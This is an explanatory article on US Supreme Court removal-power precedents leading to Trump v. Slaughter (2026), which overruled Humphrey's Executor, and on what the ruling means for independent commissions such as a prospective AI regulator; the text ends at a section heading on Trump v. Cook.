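# Trump v. Slaughter, Humphrey's Executor and the Legal Fate of an Independent AI Commission

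## What made a federal agency independent before 2025?

In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the President may fire members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law, for any reason or none. The Court also overruled *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the precedent that had let Congress forbid such firings. The ruling matters for the design of a federal AI regulator because lawmakers who wanted a regulator to have some independence from the White House had usually chosen a body structured like the FTC.

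Such an agency is a multimember commission that decides by vote, whereas a single secretary runs an ordinary department. The FTC, which Congress created in 1914, has five commissioners. The President nominates them and the Senate confirms them, which makes them principal officers, the constitutional term for senior officials chosen in this way. Congress staggered their seven-year terms so that the leadership would never change all at once. No more than three of the five may belong to one party. Until 2026 the law also let the President remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", a restriction known as for-cause protection. By the time the Supreme Court decided *Seila Law LLC v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* in 2020, nearly identical wording covered some two dozen commissions.

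The word "independent" in a statute is a poor guide to whether an agency's leaders had protection from removal. In the Supreme Court's *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), Justice Samuel Alito listed bodies that Congress had called independent without limiting removal, among them the Peace Corps and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. The section of the FTC's statute that gave its commissioners for-cause protection does not use the word.

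For-cause protection matters more than the other features because they depend on it. A seven-year term guarantees little if the President can end it at any time, and a cap of three members per party does not require the President to keep the other two commissioners. Officials also have most reason to obey whoever can dismiss them. A President can act on the removal power quickly. Within an hour of the *Collins* decision, which made the director of the federal housing finance regulator removable at will, a White House official indicated that President Biden would replace him, as Howe (2021) reported in *Despite constitutional violation, court rejects broad relief for shareholders of mortgage giants*.

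### The clauses in dispute

The Constitution has no clause on the removal of executive officers, so both sides argue from more general language. Article II vests "the executive Power" in a President, who must "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". It also lets the President appoint principal officers with the Senate's consent. Congress may let the President alone, the courts or the heads of departments appoint inferior officers, who work under a principal officer's supervision.

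Supporters of a broad removal power rely on the first two clauses. They argue that the President must execute the laws but cannot do it alone, so he must control the people who help him, and control requires the power to fire them. Defenders of for-cause protection answer that Congress creates the offices and may pass laws that are "necessary and proper" to make them work. In 1935, lawyers for Humphrey's estate added that Congress had long restricted whom a President could appoint, even though the Constitution expressly grants the appointment power. They argued that the removal power, which is only implied, should be no harder to restrict.

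Members of the First Congress debated who could remove executive officers in 1789, when they set up the Department of Foreign Affairs. Some thought the Senate had to consent to a removal, others thought Congress could choose the rule, and James Madison held that removal was part of the executive power and that Congress could not limit it. Congress settled on wording that assumed the President already had the removal power. The majority in *Slaughter* treated this "Decision of 1789" as close to conclusive. The three dissenters found a wider and more nuanced range of views among the founding generation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

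### From a postmaster to an accounting board

The leading early case is *Myers v. United States* (1926). An 1876 statute allowed the President to remove a postmaster only with the Senate's consent. Woodrow Wilson fired Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without asking the Senate, and Myers sued for back pay. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former President, rejected the claim and held the statute invalid. He reasoned that a President can execute the laws only through subordinates and must be able to remove "those for whom he can not continue to be responsible". He relied heavily on the events of 1789, and wrote that every Congress had followed that precedent for 74 years, until the quarrel between Andrew Johnson and congressional Republicans after the Civil War.

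Taft's language in *Myers* was broad enough to cover every executive officer, but the statute before him gave the Senate a veto over dismissals. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Court did not decide whether Congress could list the permissible grounds for removal and leave the decision to the President.

That question reached the Court nine years later. William Humphrey, whom Herbert Hoover had appointed to the FTC, was openly hostile to much of the commission's work and had called the agency "an instrument of oppression and disturbance and injury". Franklin Roosevelt asked him to resign two years into his seven-year term. Humphrey refused, and Roosevelt fired him in a one-line letter that gave no cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and the executor of his estate sued for the unpaid salary.

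The government first argued that the statute did not restrict the President's power to remove commissioners. Solicitor General Stanley Reed told the Court that Congress had named three grounds for removal but had not ruled out others, and that the Court had read the same words that way in a 1903 case about a customs appraiser. The Court disagreed, because Congress had fixed the commissioners' terms and had wanted a non-partisan body of experts. On the constitutional question, Justice George Sutherland, writing for a unanimous Court, confined *Myers* to "purely executive officers" and placed the FTC outside that class because its duties were "neither political nor executive, but predominantly quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative".

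Sutherland classed the FTC's investigations and reports to Congress as quasi-legislative, because they aided the legislature, and its advice to courts on antitrust remedies as quasi-judicial, because it aided the courts. The commission also brought and decided charges that companies had used "unfair methods of competition", which he considered partly quasi-legislative and partly quasi-judicial. He conceded that the commission might perform some "executive function" in doing this work, but denied that this was executive power in the constitutional sense. Congress could therefore forbid the President to remove commissioners except for cause. The Court left "a field of doubt" to later cases, covering officials who fell between a postmaster and a trade commissioner.

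This account was weakest on enforcement, since charging private companies with breaking a federal statute is very close to executing the law. For decades this made little practical difference. Courts at first applied the precedent broadly to multimember boards, and Teaching American History's *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* says the decision defined the legal grounds for many later commissions.

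The Supreme Court upheld a commissioner's protection on this basis only once more, in *Wiener v. United States* (1958). The case concerned the War Claims Commission, whose three members ruled on compensation claims arising from the Second World War. The statute had no removal clause, but the Court read one into it, reasoning that a body that only decides claims needs complete freedom from executive interference. Most of the opinion concerned what Congress had meant, with only one paragraph of constitutional analysis.

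*Morrison v. Olson* (1988) upheld a limit on the President's power to remove an official whose work was plainly executive. The independent counsel, a prosecutor appointed to investigate alleged crimes by senior government officials, could be removed only for good cause. The Court stopped relying on the "quasi" labels and considered instead whether the restriction impeded the President's ability to perform his constitutional duty. It concluded that the restriction did not, because the counsel was an inferior officer with a limited assignment and no policymaking role.

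*Morrison* both strengthened and weakened the legal case for independent commissions. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in *Slaughter*, read it as having applied and expanded *Humphrey's Executor*, and its test left Congress more room than asking whether an agency's powers were "quasi-legislative" or "quasi-judicial". But the *Morrison* majority said in a footnote that the FTC's powers in 1935 would now count as executive, "at least to some degree". This removed the factual premise Sutherland had used to distinguish the commission from a postmaster.

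The Court ruled against Congress in *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010). An accounting firm under investigation objected that the board's members had two layers of protection from removal. The Securities and Exchange Commission could remove them only for cause, and the Court assumed that the President could remove the commissioners only for cause. The President therefore could not fire the board's members or freely fire the commissioners who supervised them. The Court refused to extend its precedents to this "new situation". It made the board's members removable at will by the commission but left the board in operation, because nothing showed that Congress would have preferred no board at all. This last question, whether the rest of a statute survives when a court strikes down one clause, is called severability.

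### *Seila Law* and the single director

In 2007 Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, proposed a consumer-finance regulator modeled on the multimember Consumer Product Safety Commission. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010 but put it under a single Director, who served a five-year term and whom the President could remove only for cause. The Director administered 19 federal statutes, wrote binding rules, decided cases in-house and could ask a federal court for penalties of up to $1 million a day. The Federal Reserve funded the bureau, outside the annual appropriations process. In 2017 the bureau demanded documents from Seila Law, a California firm that provided debt-related legal services. The firm refused, arguing that an official with this much power could not be so insulated from the President.

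Five Justices agreed, and Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Congress may not give for-cause protection to the sole head of an agency with significant executive power. He relied partly on history, since the bureau's defenders had found only four other examples: the Comptroller of the Currency, for one year during the Civil War, and the heads of the Office of Special Counsel, the Social Security Administration and the Federal Housing Finance Agency. Roberts considered the last three recent and contested, and thought none had power over private parties comparable to the bureau's.

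He also argued from the Constitution's structure. The Framers divided power everywhere except in the Presidency, and in return they made the President answerable to the voters. A lone Director had "no colleagues to persuade" and did not face voters. The five-year term made this worse, because a President elected in 2028 might never appoint a Director and would have no chair or other members to appoint instead.

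Paul Clement, whom the Court had appointed to defend the bureau because the government would not, suggested that the Court could avoid the constitutional problem by reading "inefficiency" and "neglect of duty" loosely enough to let a President fire a Director over general policy disagreements. Roberts declined, writing that *Humphrey's Executor* had implicitly rejected that reading. He added that a bureau whose head had to follow the President's policies or lose the job would not be the independent one Congress had described.

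Roberts left the older precedents standing but read them narrowly, as two exceptions to the general rule that the President can remove officers at will. One covered multimember expert agencies "that do not wield substantial executive power". The other, taken mainly from *Morrison*, covered inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority. He added that the *Humphrey's Executor* exception depended on the powers the Court had considered in 1935, even if the FTC may have had others. Those powers did not include seeking heavy penalties from private parties in court. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting for four Justices, would have let Congress design agencies as the times required, so long as the President could still carry out his constitutional duties, a test that Roberts thought set no real limit.

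The firm also wanted the Court to disable the whole bureau. Seven Justices instead severed the for-cause clause, which left the bureau's powers intact and made its Director removable at will. In a part of the opinion that only Justices Alito and Brett Kavanaugh joined, Roberts added that Congress could still choose another solution, "for example, converting the CFPB into a multimember agency".

That sentence suggested that several protected commissioners might hold the powers that one protected Director could not. It was a weak basis for designing a regulator, because it had only three votes and decided nothing in the case. It also fit badly with the majority's account of the exception for commissions, which covered only those without "substantial executive power". A five-member bureau that could still write binding rules and seek penalties of $1 million a day would hardly have lacked that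 power.

### *Collins v. Yellen* and the limits of undoing the past

A year later the Court applied the single-director rule to the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The agency took control of both during the 2008 crisis and arranged for the Treasury to support them. In 2012 it agreed that they would pay the Treasury their entire net worth each quarter, less a small reserve. Shareholders who received none of that money sued, arguing among other things that the agency's director was unconstitutionally protected from removal.

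Aaron Nielson, the lawyer the Court had appointed to defend the statute, stressed that this agency was much smaller than the consumer bureau. It administered one statute rather than 19, oversaw a few government-sponsored companies rather than millions of people and businesses, and had little comparable authority to make and enforce rules. Alito answered for the majority that the "nature and breadth" of an agency's authority did not decide the matter, because the President needs control over subordinates "whenever an agency does important work" and judges are badly placed to rank agencies by importance. He also thought the comparison was unclear. For instance, a council of financial regulators could veto the consumer bureau's rules in an emergency, but no board could set aside the housing agency's.

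Nielson also argued that an agency running a failing company acts like a private manager, but Alito replied that it still has to interpret and carry out a federal statute, which is executive work. Nielson then pointed out that Congress had required only "cause" for removal, which would cover a director who disobeyed a lawful order. Alito held that even a modest restriction was unconstitutional, because a President must be able to dismiss the sole head of an agency over "different views of policy" or a loss of confidence.

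Kagan accepted the result because she considered herself bound by *Seila Law*, but she objected to the majority's reasoning. *Seila Law* had repeatedly limited its rule to directors with *significant* executive power. The majority dropped that limit unnecessarily, since the housing agency had plenty of such power. Her objection is well founded as a reading of *Seila Law*. After *Collins*, though, a narrow remit no longer protected an agency's single director from being removed at will.

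The shareholders won their constitutional claim, but the Supreme Court did not set aside the 2012 agreement or order the money returned. It distinguished an unlawful limit on firing an official from an unlawful appointment, which leaves the official without authority to act. The housing directors were validly appointed, so their decisions were not automatically void even though the limit on firing them was unlawful. Moreover, an acting director had adopted the agreement, and the statute did not protect acting directors from being fired.

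A firm that wants to undo a past decision on this ground must therefore show that the restriction on removal caused it harm. *Three Views of the Administrative State* (Nielson 2021) explains that an invalid clause alone is not enough. The firm can sue if the agency's action injured it, but that injury does not entitle it to relief. Alito gave two examples of sufficient proof: a President tried to fire the director and a court blocked the attempt, or a President publicly criticized the director's actions and declared that only the statute prevented a dismissal.

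Justice Neil Gorsuch called this a guessing game and asked how a court could learn what a President would have done without questioning the President or close aides. Kagan welcomed the rule because it would protect the many decisions that no President notices, such as the hundreds of thousands the Social Security Administration makes each year. *What Collins v. Yellen Means for Administrative Law*, written for the Yale Journal on Regulation by a lawyer who had worked with Nielson on the case, described the outcome as a broader standard than *Seila Law*'s with a weakened remedy.

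### The position in January 2025

Neither *Seila Law* nor *Collins* concerned a multimember commission, and the Court left *Humphrey's Executor* in place in both. Lower courts had to keep applying it, especially to the FTC, because only the Supreme Court can overrule its own precedents. But in *Seila Law* in 2020, the Court had written that the central conclusion of the 1935 decision, that the FTC exercised no executive power, "has not withstood the test of time". A commissioner fired without cause in early 2025 could therefore expect to win in the lower courts but had good reason to worry about losing at the Supreme Court.

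## How did the firing of two trade commissioners reach the Supreme Court?

When President Trump returned to office in January 2025, three of the FTC's five commissioners were Democrats. He chose a new chair on his first day, and the outgoing chair, Lina Khan, resigned a few weeks later, leaving two members from each party. On 18 March, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Judge Rules Trump Unlawfully Fired FTC Commissioner* (2025), he fired both remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He wrote that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and that Article II gave him the authority to remove them. He named none of the causes listed in the statute, so the firings were lawful only if the statute was unconstitutional.

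Slaughter and Bedoya sued. Trump dismissed dozens of officials with for-cause protection, and members of at least eight agencies challenged their dismissals in court, according to the Congressional Research Service. Two of the other cases reached the Supreme Court before Slaughter's.

### The *Wilcox* order

Trump had fired Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board, which rules on disputes between employers and unions, and Cathy Harris from the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal. In early March 2025, district judges ordered the government to let both women return to work. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend those orders because the Supreme Court had repeatedly described *Humphrey's Executor* as binding.

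In *Trump v. Wilcox* (2025), the government then asked the Supreme Court for a stay that would keep Wilcox and Harris out of office while their cases continued. Chief Justice Roberts granted a temporary stay on 9 April, and the full Court extended it on 22 May in an unsigned order, with three Justices dissenting.

The majority wrote that the government was likely to show that both boards exercised "considerable executive power", but it did not decide whether they fell within an exception to the President's removal power. It judged that the government would suffer more harm if a removed officer went on using executive power than a wrongfully removed officer would suffer from being kept from her duties. It added that a stay would prevent a disruptive series of removals and reinstatements.

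Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, objected that the Court's emergency docket "should not be used to overrule or revise existing law". The Justices decide emergency applications quickly, with little briefing and usually no oral argument. She pointed out that the Court normally grants a stay only to a party that is likely to win, yet the majority had declined to say whether the government was. If "considerable" executive power was enough to take a board outside the *Humphrey's Executor* exception, she wrote, the majority had left nothing of that precedent, without even naming it.

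She also thought the majority had weighed the wrong interests. She cared about the public's interest in having agencies work as Congress had designed them, and gave little weight to whether two officials kept their jobs. Fourteen Presidents had lived with these restrictions since 1935, so she saw no urgent need to fire anyone before the Court had heard the case properly. Wilcox and Harris were already back at work when the government applied for the stay, so the stay itself caused disruption by removing them again.

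### Slaughter wins twice

Bedoya formally resigned in June 2025. Law & Crime reported that Judge Loren AliKhan of the district court in Washington therefore dismissed his claims as moot. She reasoned that an order to treat him as a commissioner would achieve nothing, since he no longer claimed the position.

On 17 July AliKhan ruled for Slaughter without a trial in *Slaughter v. Trump* (2025), in the US District Court for the District of Columbia. She considered herself bound by *Humphrey's Executor*. She declared Slaughter a rightful commissioner until her term ends on 25 September 2029 and, according to EPIC's *FTC Commissioner Slaughter Reinstated by Court* (2025), barred FTC officials from interfering with Slaughter's work. She wrote that the administration could take its "quarrels with *Humphrey's Executor*" to the Supreme Court.

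The government asked the D.C. Circuit for a stay on 21 July, and the court granted a brief one that day while it considered the request. Two days later, in *Trump v. Boyle* (2025), the US Supreme Court let Trump's removal of members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission take effect. It explained that its interim orders do not settle the merits but should guide how other courts use their discretion "in like cases". The next day, according to the government's *Trump v. Slaughter Appendix* (2025), AliKhan refused to suspend her own ruling.

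*Humphrey's Executor* still bound the lower courts, but *Wilcox* and *Boyle* now indicated that a fired commissioner should stay out of office until the appeals were over, even if the firing was unlawful. In principle, a judge could follow both by ruling for Slaughter and then suspending the ruling. But a court deciding whether to suspend a ruling must also consider who is likely to win, and *Humphrey's Executor* favored Slaughter.

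On 2 September the D.C. Circuit refused the stay by two votes to one, as Bloomberg Government's *FTC Commissioner Can Stay in Office for Now, Court Says* (2025) reported. The majority distinguished *Wilcox*, which concerned a different agency, and added that the Supreme Court had known about the FTC's substantial executive power for decades and had still left the precedent in place. Judge Neomi Rao dissented, arguing that *Humphrey's Executor* did not authorize a "headless fourth branch" of government that wielded "considerable executive power," a phrase she took from *Wilcox*.

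The majority had the stronger argument about a lower court's duty, since no precedent could have been closer to Slaughter's case, but Rao's position was closer to what the Supreme Court would do. On 22 September the Court granted the stay and certiorari before judgment, taking the case before the D.C. Circuit had decided the appeal. Kagan again dissented, joined by Sotomayor and Jackson, because *Humphrey's Executor* was still the law.

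The Court asked the parties whether the FTC's for-cause protection violated the separation of powers and, if so, whether to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*. It also asked whether courts may reinstate an official whom a President has removed in violation of a statute (Ballotpedia, *Supreme Court hears arguments on limits to presidential removal power*, 2025).

### What each side asked for

The government argued that Article II gives the President all of the executive power, so Congress cannot limit the removal of principal officers who use it. When Justice Clarence Thomas asked for one permissible restriction at a multimember agency such as the FTC, Solicitor General D. John Sauer said there was none, and that even an arbitrary firing would be a matter for voters rather than judges. Sauer wanted the Court to overrule *Humphrey's Executor* outright, and in a footnote to its brief the government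 also invited it to overrule *Wiener*, the 1958 war-claims case. As a fallback, the government argued that no court could put Slaughter back in office even if Trump had broken the law.

Slaughter relied mainly on precedent and long practice. Her brief argued that Congress may "reasonably" decide that a President needs cause to remove some officers. Her lawyer, Amit Agarwal, told the Justices that Congress had created more than two dozen agencies with this protection since 1887, and that Presidents had signed the laws. He said no Supreme Court decision had struck down a single layer of for-cause protection for commission members.

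He also proposed a limit on Congress, which could not shield officers from removal if they used powers that belong to the President alone. He relied on *Trump v. United States* (2024), the presidential immunity case, in which the Court called the President's authority over certain criminal investigations and prosecutions "conclusive and preclusive". He argued that civil enforcement was executive work, but that the Constitution did not commit it to the President's sole discretion.

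As a fallback, he argued that if the FTC had acquired a power that a protected commissioner could not hold, the Court should sever that power and keep the protection. Sauer replied that he could not think of any FTC power that was not executive, so this approach would leave the commission with almost nothing to do.

### How far did the government's argument go?

According to the Supreme Court's transcript, the argument on 8 December 2025 lasted two and a half hours. Kagan pressed Sauer on the limits of his theory, asking why the rule would end with commissioners if all executive power belongs to the President.

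Sauer accepted that his argument would cover the labor and merit boards, although they do nearly all their work through trial-like proceedings. He said the government had not challenged protections for inferior officers in this case, but conceded that they "would be problematic", since the postmaster in *Myers* had been an inferior officer. He said the government had not challenged protections for ordinary civil servants either, and noted that Congress had already exempted some policymaking staff from the usual protections. He thought judges would have to decide for each specialized tribunal outside the regular judiciary, such as the Tax Court, whether its work was judicial or executive.

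Most of these answers described what the government had chosen to challenge, but Kagan asked what its theory allowed. She told Sauer that "logic has consequences", and that a footnote reserving other cases would do little good if the opinion's reasoning decided them. Justice Alito asked what the Court could write to leave those cases open. Sauer suggested copying a passage from *Free Enterprise Fund*, in which the Court had declined to make general pronouncements about officials whose positions nobody had briefed.

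Justice Amy Coney Barrett explored narrower grounds for the President's removal power. She suggested that a power based on the President's duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed might cover only officers with significant discretion, and that one based on the power to appoint might exclude inferior officers. Sauer did not deny that narrower grounds existed, but he urged the Court to rely on the clause that vests executive power in the President.

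Kagan also worried about what she called a bargain. Over a century, Congress had given these agencies broad power to write rules and decide cases, largely on the understanding that no President would control them. If the Court removed the commissioners' protection from being fired but left the agencies' powers in place, the President would gain authority that Congress had never meant to give him. Sauer answered that rulemaking and adjudication by agencies count as executive action under the Constitution, so the President should control them. Justice Gorsuch agreed that there had been a bargain but saw it as a reason for the Court to enforce stricter limits on how much lawmaking power Congress can hand over.

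Justice Jackson asked why the President's interest in control should outweigh Congress's judgment that nonpartisan experts should decide certain questions, when Congress also answers to voters. Sauer replied that Congress's power is limited to creating offices and defining their duties.

### What Slaughter's lawyer conceded

The conservative Justices asked Agarwal a similar question, whether Congress could replace a cabinet secretary with a protected commission. He said it could not for the Departments of State, Justice and Defense, and probably not for Homeland Security. When Roberts asked about Veterans Affairs and Education, Agarwal said this was "probably within the realm of possibility". He thought most departments could not be converted as they stood, because they had some criminal investigative authority or another power that belonged to the President alone.

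Gorsuch found the line between criminal and civil enforcement hard to defend. He said that under Agarwal's theory, an official who brought a minor criminal charge would have to answer to the President, while one who sought "ruinous fines and penalties" in a civil case would not. Sauer argued in rebuttal that the theory made the limits of presidential control depend on which powers a statute happened to include.

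Justice Kavanaugh imagined a Congress and President of the same party creating commissions with terms of ten years or more, no partisan balance and a chair whom the next President could not replace. Agarwal replied that the Court could strike down an arrangement that left a President too little power to supervise, and that the FTC would pass any such test because its members' terms were staggered and the President could choose its chair. Kagan thought these hypotheticals were remote because most commissions had nearly the same design and members of Congress knew that neither party would govern forever.

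Agarwal also conceded some legal points. He accepted that *Seila Law* was correct, not merely binding, because a single protected director posed a particular danger to liberty. When Alito asked why two commissioners with one-year terms would be so different from one director, Agarwal answered that shorter terms would only increase a President's influence, but that he knew of no two-headed agency in American history. He also accepted that Article II establishes "a general default presidential removal power", but insisted that the text does not mark where that power ends and Congress's begins. Under questioning from Kavanaugh, he agreed that an FTC commissioner could refuse a President's request for tougher enforcement or a particular rule, and that the President could do nothing about it.

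These concessions made Agarwal's position more credible but harder to win with. He could no longer rely on the 1935 claim that the FTC did not exercise executive power, so he needed history to justify an exception. Barrett got him to agree that the commissions of the 1790s, which managed matters such as the public debt, had nothing like the FTC's range of powers. She then asked him to assume that practice had settled the question in the President's favor by 1887, when Congress created the first modern regulatory commission. Agarwal said that the following 150 years of practice could still count as a new settlement.

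Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Signals It Backs Trump on Firing Agency Heads* (2025) described a conservative majority that seemed ready to let Trump remove Slaughter permanently.

### Can a court give a fired official the job back?

Kavanaugh, otherwise sympathetic to Sauer, said he had "real doubts" about the government's fallback argument that courts could not order reinstatement. If that were right, a President could remove even an official whom Congress had validly protected, as long as the government kept paying the official's salary. That would defeat any exception the Court might recognize. Kavanaugh also thought the argument conflicted with *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), in which the Court recognized that judges could order an official to deliver a commission to a man entitled to his office.

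Sauer replied that *Marbury* involved a judicial office, so it did not raise the same concern about interfering with the President's control of the executive branch. He also cited *Wilcox*, where the majority had judged the harm to the government greater than the harm to a wrongfully removed officer. But that comparison concerned only who should hold the office during an appeal, and Sauer acknowledged that it did not bind the Court on a final remedy. Because the Court decided that Trump could lawfully fire Slaughter, it did not need to decide whether a judge could have reinstated her.

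## What did the Court decide, and why did it spare the Federal Reserve?

Chief Justice Roberts wrote the Supreme Court's majority opinion in *Slaughter*, and Justices Thomas, Alito, Gorsuch, Kavanaugh and Barrett joined all or most of it. He accepted the government's view that the Constitution gives all executive power to one President. Subordinates therefore use the President's power and must answer to him. They will do so only if he can dismiss them at will, so Congress may not restrict his reasons for dismissing them.

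Roberts began with the 1780s, when most state governors could act only with a council's consent. Some delegates to the Constitutional Convention feared that a single national executive would become a king, but the Convention chose to have one President. Alexander Hamilton defended the choice in *The Federalist*, a series of essays urging ratification, arguing that a divided executive "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". He also described senior officials as the President's "assistants or deputies".

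Justice Sotomayor, dissenting with Justices Kagan and Jackson, accepted that there is one President but denied that this entitles him to remove officials at will. The only method of removing officials that the Constitution mentions is impeachment, a power it gives to Congress. Parliament had often limited the Crown's power to dismiss senior officials, so she doubted that "executive power" included an unlimited removal power in 1787. She also did not think such a power could come from the power to appoint, which the President shares with the Senate, or from the clause on faithful execution of the laws, which imposes a duty.

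Some of Sotomayor's best evidence also came from Hamilton. In another *Federalist* essay, he wrote that the Senate's consent would be necessary "to displace as well as to appoint" officials, so he evidently thought that having a single President was compatible with a limit on removal. Roberts replied that "displace" might have meant "replace", and that by 1793 Hamilton was describing removal as part of the executive power. Sotomayor noted that Joseph Story and James Kent, two leading legal writers of the early nineteenth century, had understood the essay to be about removal. Hamilton's later change of view weakens him as evidence for either side, but the essay counts against Roberts's claim that removal at will is a "necessary corollary" of having one President.

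### What Congress settled in 1789

Roberts's main historical evidence was the 1789 debate over the Department of Foreign Affairs. In the draft bill, the department's secretary was "to be removable by the President". Madison's allies, who thought Congress could not limit the removal power, persuaded the House to delete those words because they might suggest that Congress was granting the power. The House substituted a clause about who would keep the department's records whenever the President removed the secretary, which implied that the President already had the power. Congress did the same for the War and Treasury departments. Chief Justice John Marshall later wrote that the removal power was "fixed in the constitution".

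Sotomayor answered that the House had debated a different question, whether the Senate had to agree to removals. No version of the bill barred Congress from limiting the President's reasons for removal, so no member voted on that point. She quoted the legal scholar Saikrishna Prakash, who concluded in 2006 that the 1789 decision "did not endorse the view that Congress lacked authority" to modify the removal power. In his account of the 1789 debates, Roberts cited a 2023 article that Prakash co-wrote, but only to show that the statutes implicitly recognized a constitutional power to remove. Sotomayor added that Daniel Webster, Henry Clay and John C. Calhoun, three of the most prominent senators of their time, had argued in 1835 that Congress could regulate removals. Roberts noted that by 1850 Webster considered the matter settled in the President's favor.

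Roberts thought the two questions were "one and the same". He argued that if removal is part of the executive power, Congress can no more limit it than it can limit the power to pardon. That follows if Congress accepted Madison's reasoning, and Marshall's account suggests that some contemporaries thought it had. But the words Congress enacted show only that the President could remove a secretary without the Senate's consent. The dissent better explains what Congress voted on, but the majority has good evidence of how Madison's side understood the vote.

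The two sides also disagreed about the Sinking Fund Commission, which Congress created in 1790 to stabilize the national debt. Its members were three cabinet secretaries, the Vice President and the Chief Justice. Sotomayor considered it at least partly independent because the President could not dismiss the Vice President or the Chief Justice. Roberts answered that the President could have excluded those two from the commission while leaving them in their main jobs. Sotomayor replied that no President was known to have tried this, and that the President could not have appointed a second Chief Justice to fill the seat.

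Another commission settled the states' accounts from the Revolutionary War. Its three members served until July 1792, and Sotomayor cited research suggesting that a fixed term at that time ruled out early dismissal. Roberts pointed out that the statute placed no limit on removal. None of these bodies had the protection that Congress later gave the FTC, so they are weak precedents for that protection. But they make it harder to claim that the founders always insisted on complete presidential control.

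Sotomayor put more weight on what Congress had done since 1887, when it protected members of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railroad regulator, from being fired at will. Roberts responded with *INS v. Chadha* (1983), which struck down the legislative veto even though Congress had enacted nearly 300 of them over 50 years. These vetoes let a single house of Congress cancel an executive decision. Sotomayor replied that the veto had broken explicit constitutional rules for passing laws, whereas no clause mentions an unlimited removal power.

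### Why the majority overruled *Humphrey's Executor*

Roberts wrote that the FTC was "not a close case". The commission administers some 80 statutes, and he identified three of its powers as executive:

- It writes binding rules, including rules on which business practices are "unfair or deceptive".
- It investigates companies and decides cases against them in-house, and it can order a company to comply before any court has heard the dispute.
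- It sues in federal court for penalties and refunds. One such suit ended in a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon in September 2025.

Sotomayor answered that in 1935 the FTC could already investigate, make rules and bring enforcement actions, so its basic character had not changed. This is a good reason to think *Humphrey's Executor* covered the modern commission. It also shows the precedent's weakness, because Justice Sutherland had upheld the protection on the basis that the FTC exercised "no part of the executive power". Neither Slaughter nor the dissenters defended that description, and Roberts complained that the dissent kept the parts of the decision it liked and discarded the rest.

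Roberts then applied the four factors the Court considers before overruling a precedent. On the quality of the reasoning, he thought "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" were labels for work that was simply executive. Sotomayor cited historians who had traced both terms to the early nineteenth century, when courts used them for officials with specialized duties. On consistency, Roberts noted that the Court had classed enforcement lawsuits as executive in 1976 and agency rulemaking as executive in 1983. Sotomayor replied that the Court had left the 1935 decision standing each time it came up.

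Roberts also considered the precedent unworkable. Judges had suggested that it covered all multimember agencies, only politically balanced ones, only those with little executive power, or only those almost identical to the FTC of 1935. Sotomayor blamed the confusion on the Court's own emergency orders, and noted that the Court had needed to revisit the protection of commission members only once in 90 years. Her explanation is incomplete, because one of the opinions Roberts cited dates from 2024, before those orders. But a few recent disagreements are weak evidence that Congress and the courts could not apply the rule.

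Sotomayor's strongest argument concerned the last factor, reliance. Within weeks of the 1935 decision, the House amended the bill creating the National Labor Relations Board to give its members the protection the Court had just approved. Congress later created dozens of agencies on the same understanding. Sotomayor added that businesses and citizens had planned their affairs assuming that some decisions would not depend on political favor.

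Roberts answered that Congress had no legitimate interest in keeping power that belonged to the President. He compared its position to adverse possession, the rule that lets someone gain ownership of land by occupying it for long enough. He also doubted that the agencies were free of politics, and quoted a 2001 article in which Kagan, then a law professor, wrote that insulating officials from the President tends to increase Congress's authority over them. Sotomayor objected that he had the doctrine backwards, because respect for precedent matters most when later judges think the earlier ones were wrong. In her view, an error in the earlier decision was not enough by itself to dismiss reliance on it.

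### Would a "reasonableness" test have had any limit?

Slaughter proposed a test of whether Congress had acted "reasonably", which Roberts called "neither limiting nor much of a principle". He thought it would let Congress take over the Environmental Protection Agency, the departments of Commerce, Education, and Health and Human Services, and most of the Justice Department. He also asked why the President should have any role in dismissals if independence from the President was so valuable.

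The list was somewhat unfair to Slaughter, because her lawyer had conceded at oral argument that Congress could not turn the Justice Department into a protected commission. Sotomayor added that none of these takeovers had happened in the 90 years that *Humphrey's Executor* was law. If Congress stopped a President from performing his own constitutional duties, such as conducting foreign affairs, the Court could intervene under *Morrison*. She also noted that Presidents had other ways to influence a protected commission, such as choosing its chair and shaping its budget.

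These answers make the feared takeovers unlikely, but they leave open where to draw the line on agency independence. Sotomayor thought elected politicians should usually decide, because independence means trading off accountability to the President against other values, such as stability and impartiality, while Roberts thought the Constitution had already settled the matter.

### From a footnote to the Federal Reserve exception

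The majority's rule would seem to cover the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The President appoints the seven members of its Board of Governors to staggered 14-year terms with the Senate's consent, and may remove them only "for cause". The Board writes binding rules for banks and can impose penalties on them.

The exception for the Federal Reserve began in a footnote to *Seila Law* in 2020. Roberts assumed for the sake of argument that the Federal Reserve and one of its nineteenth-century predecessors might have a special historical status, but said that the consumer bureau did not. In *Wilcox*, the 2025 case about the labor and merit boards, the fired officials warned that a ruling against them would endanger the Federal Reserve. The majority disagreed because it considered the Federal Reserve a uniquely structured, "quasi-private" body in the tradition of the First and Second Banks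 of the United States. Kagan replied in dissent that the Federal Reserve's independence, like that of the other agencies, rested largely on *Humphrey's Executor*.

In *Slaughter*, Roberts wrote only that the Federal Reserve "may have" a unique role and that the ruling should not be read as deciding whether the Fed's protection was valid. Thomas did not join that part of the opinion, so it had only five votes. The Court went further in a second decision the same day.

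### What the Court held in *Trump v. Cook*

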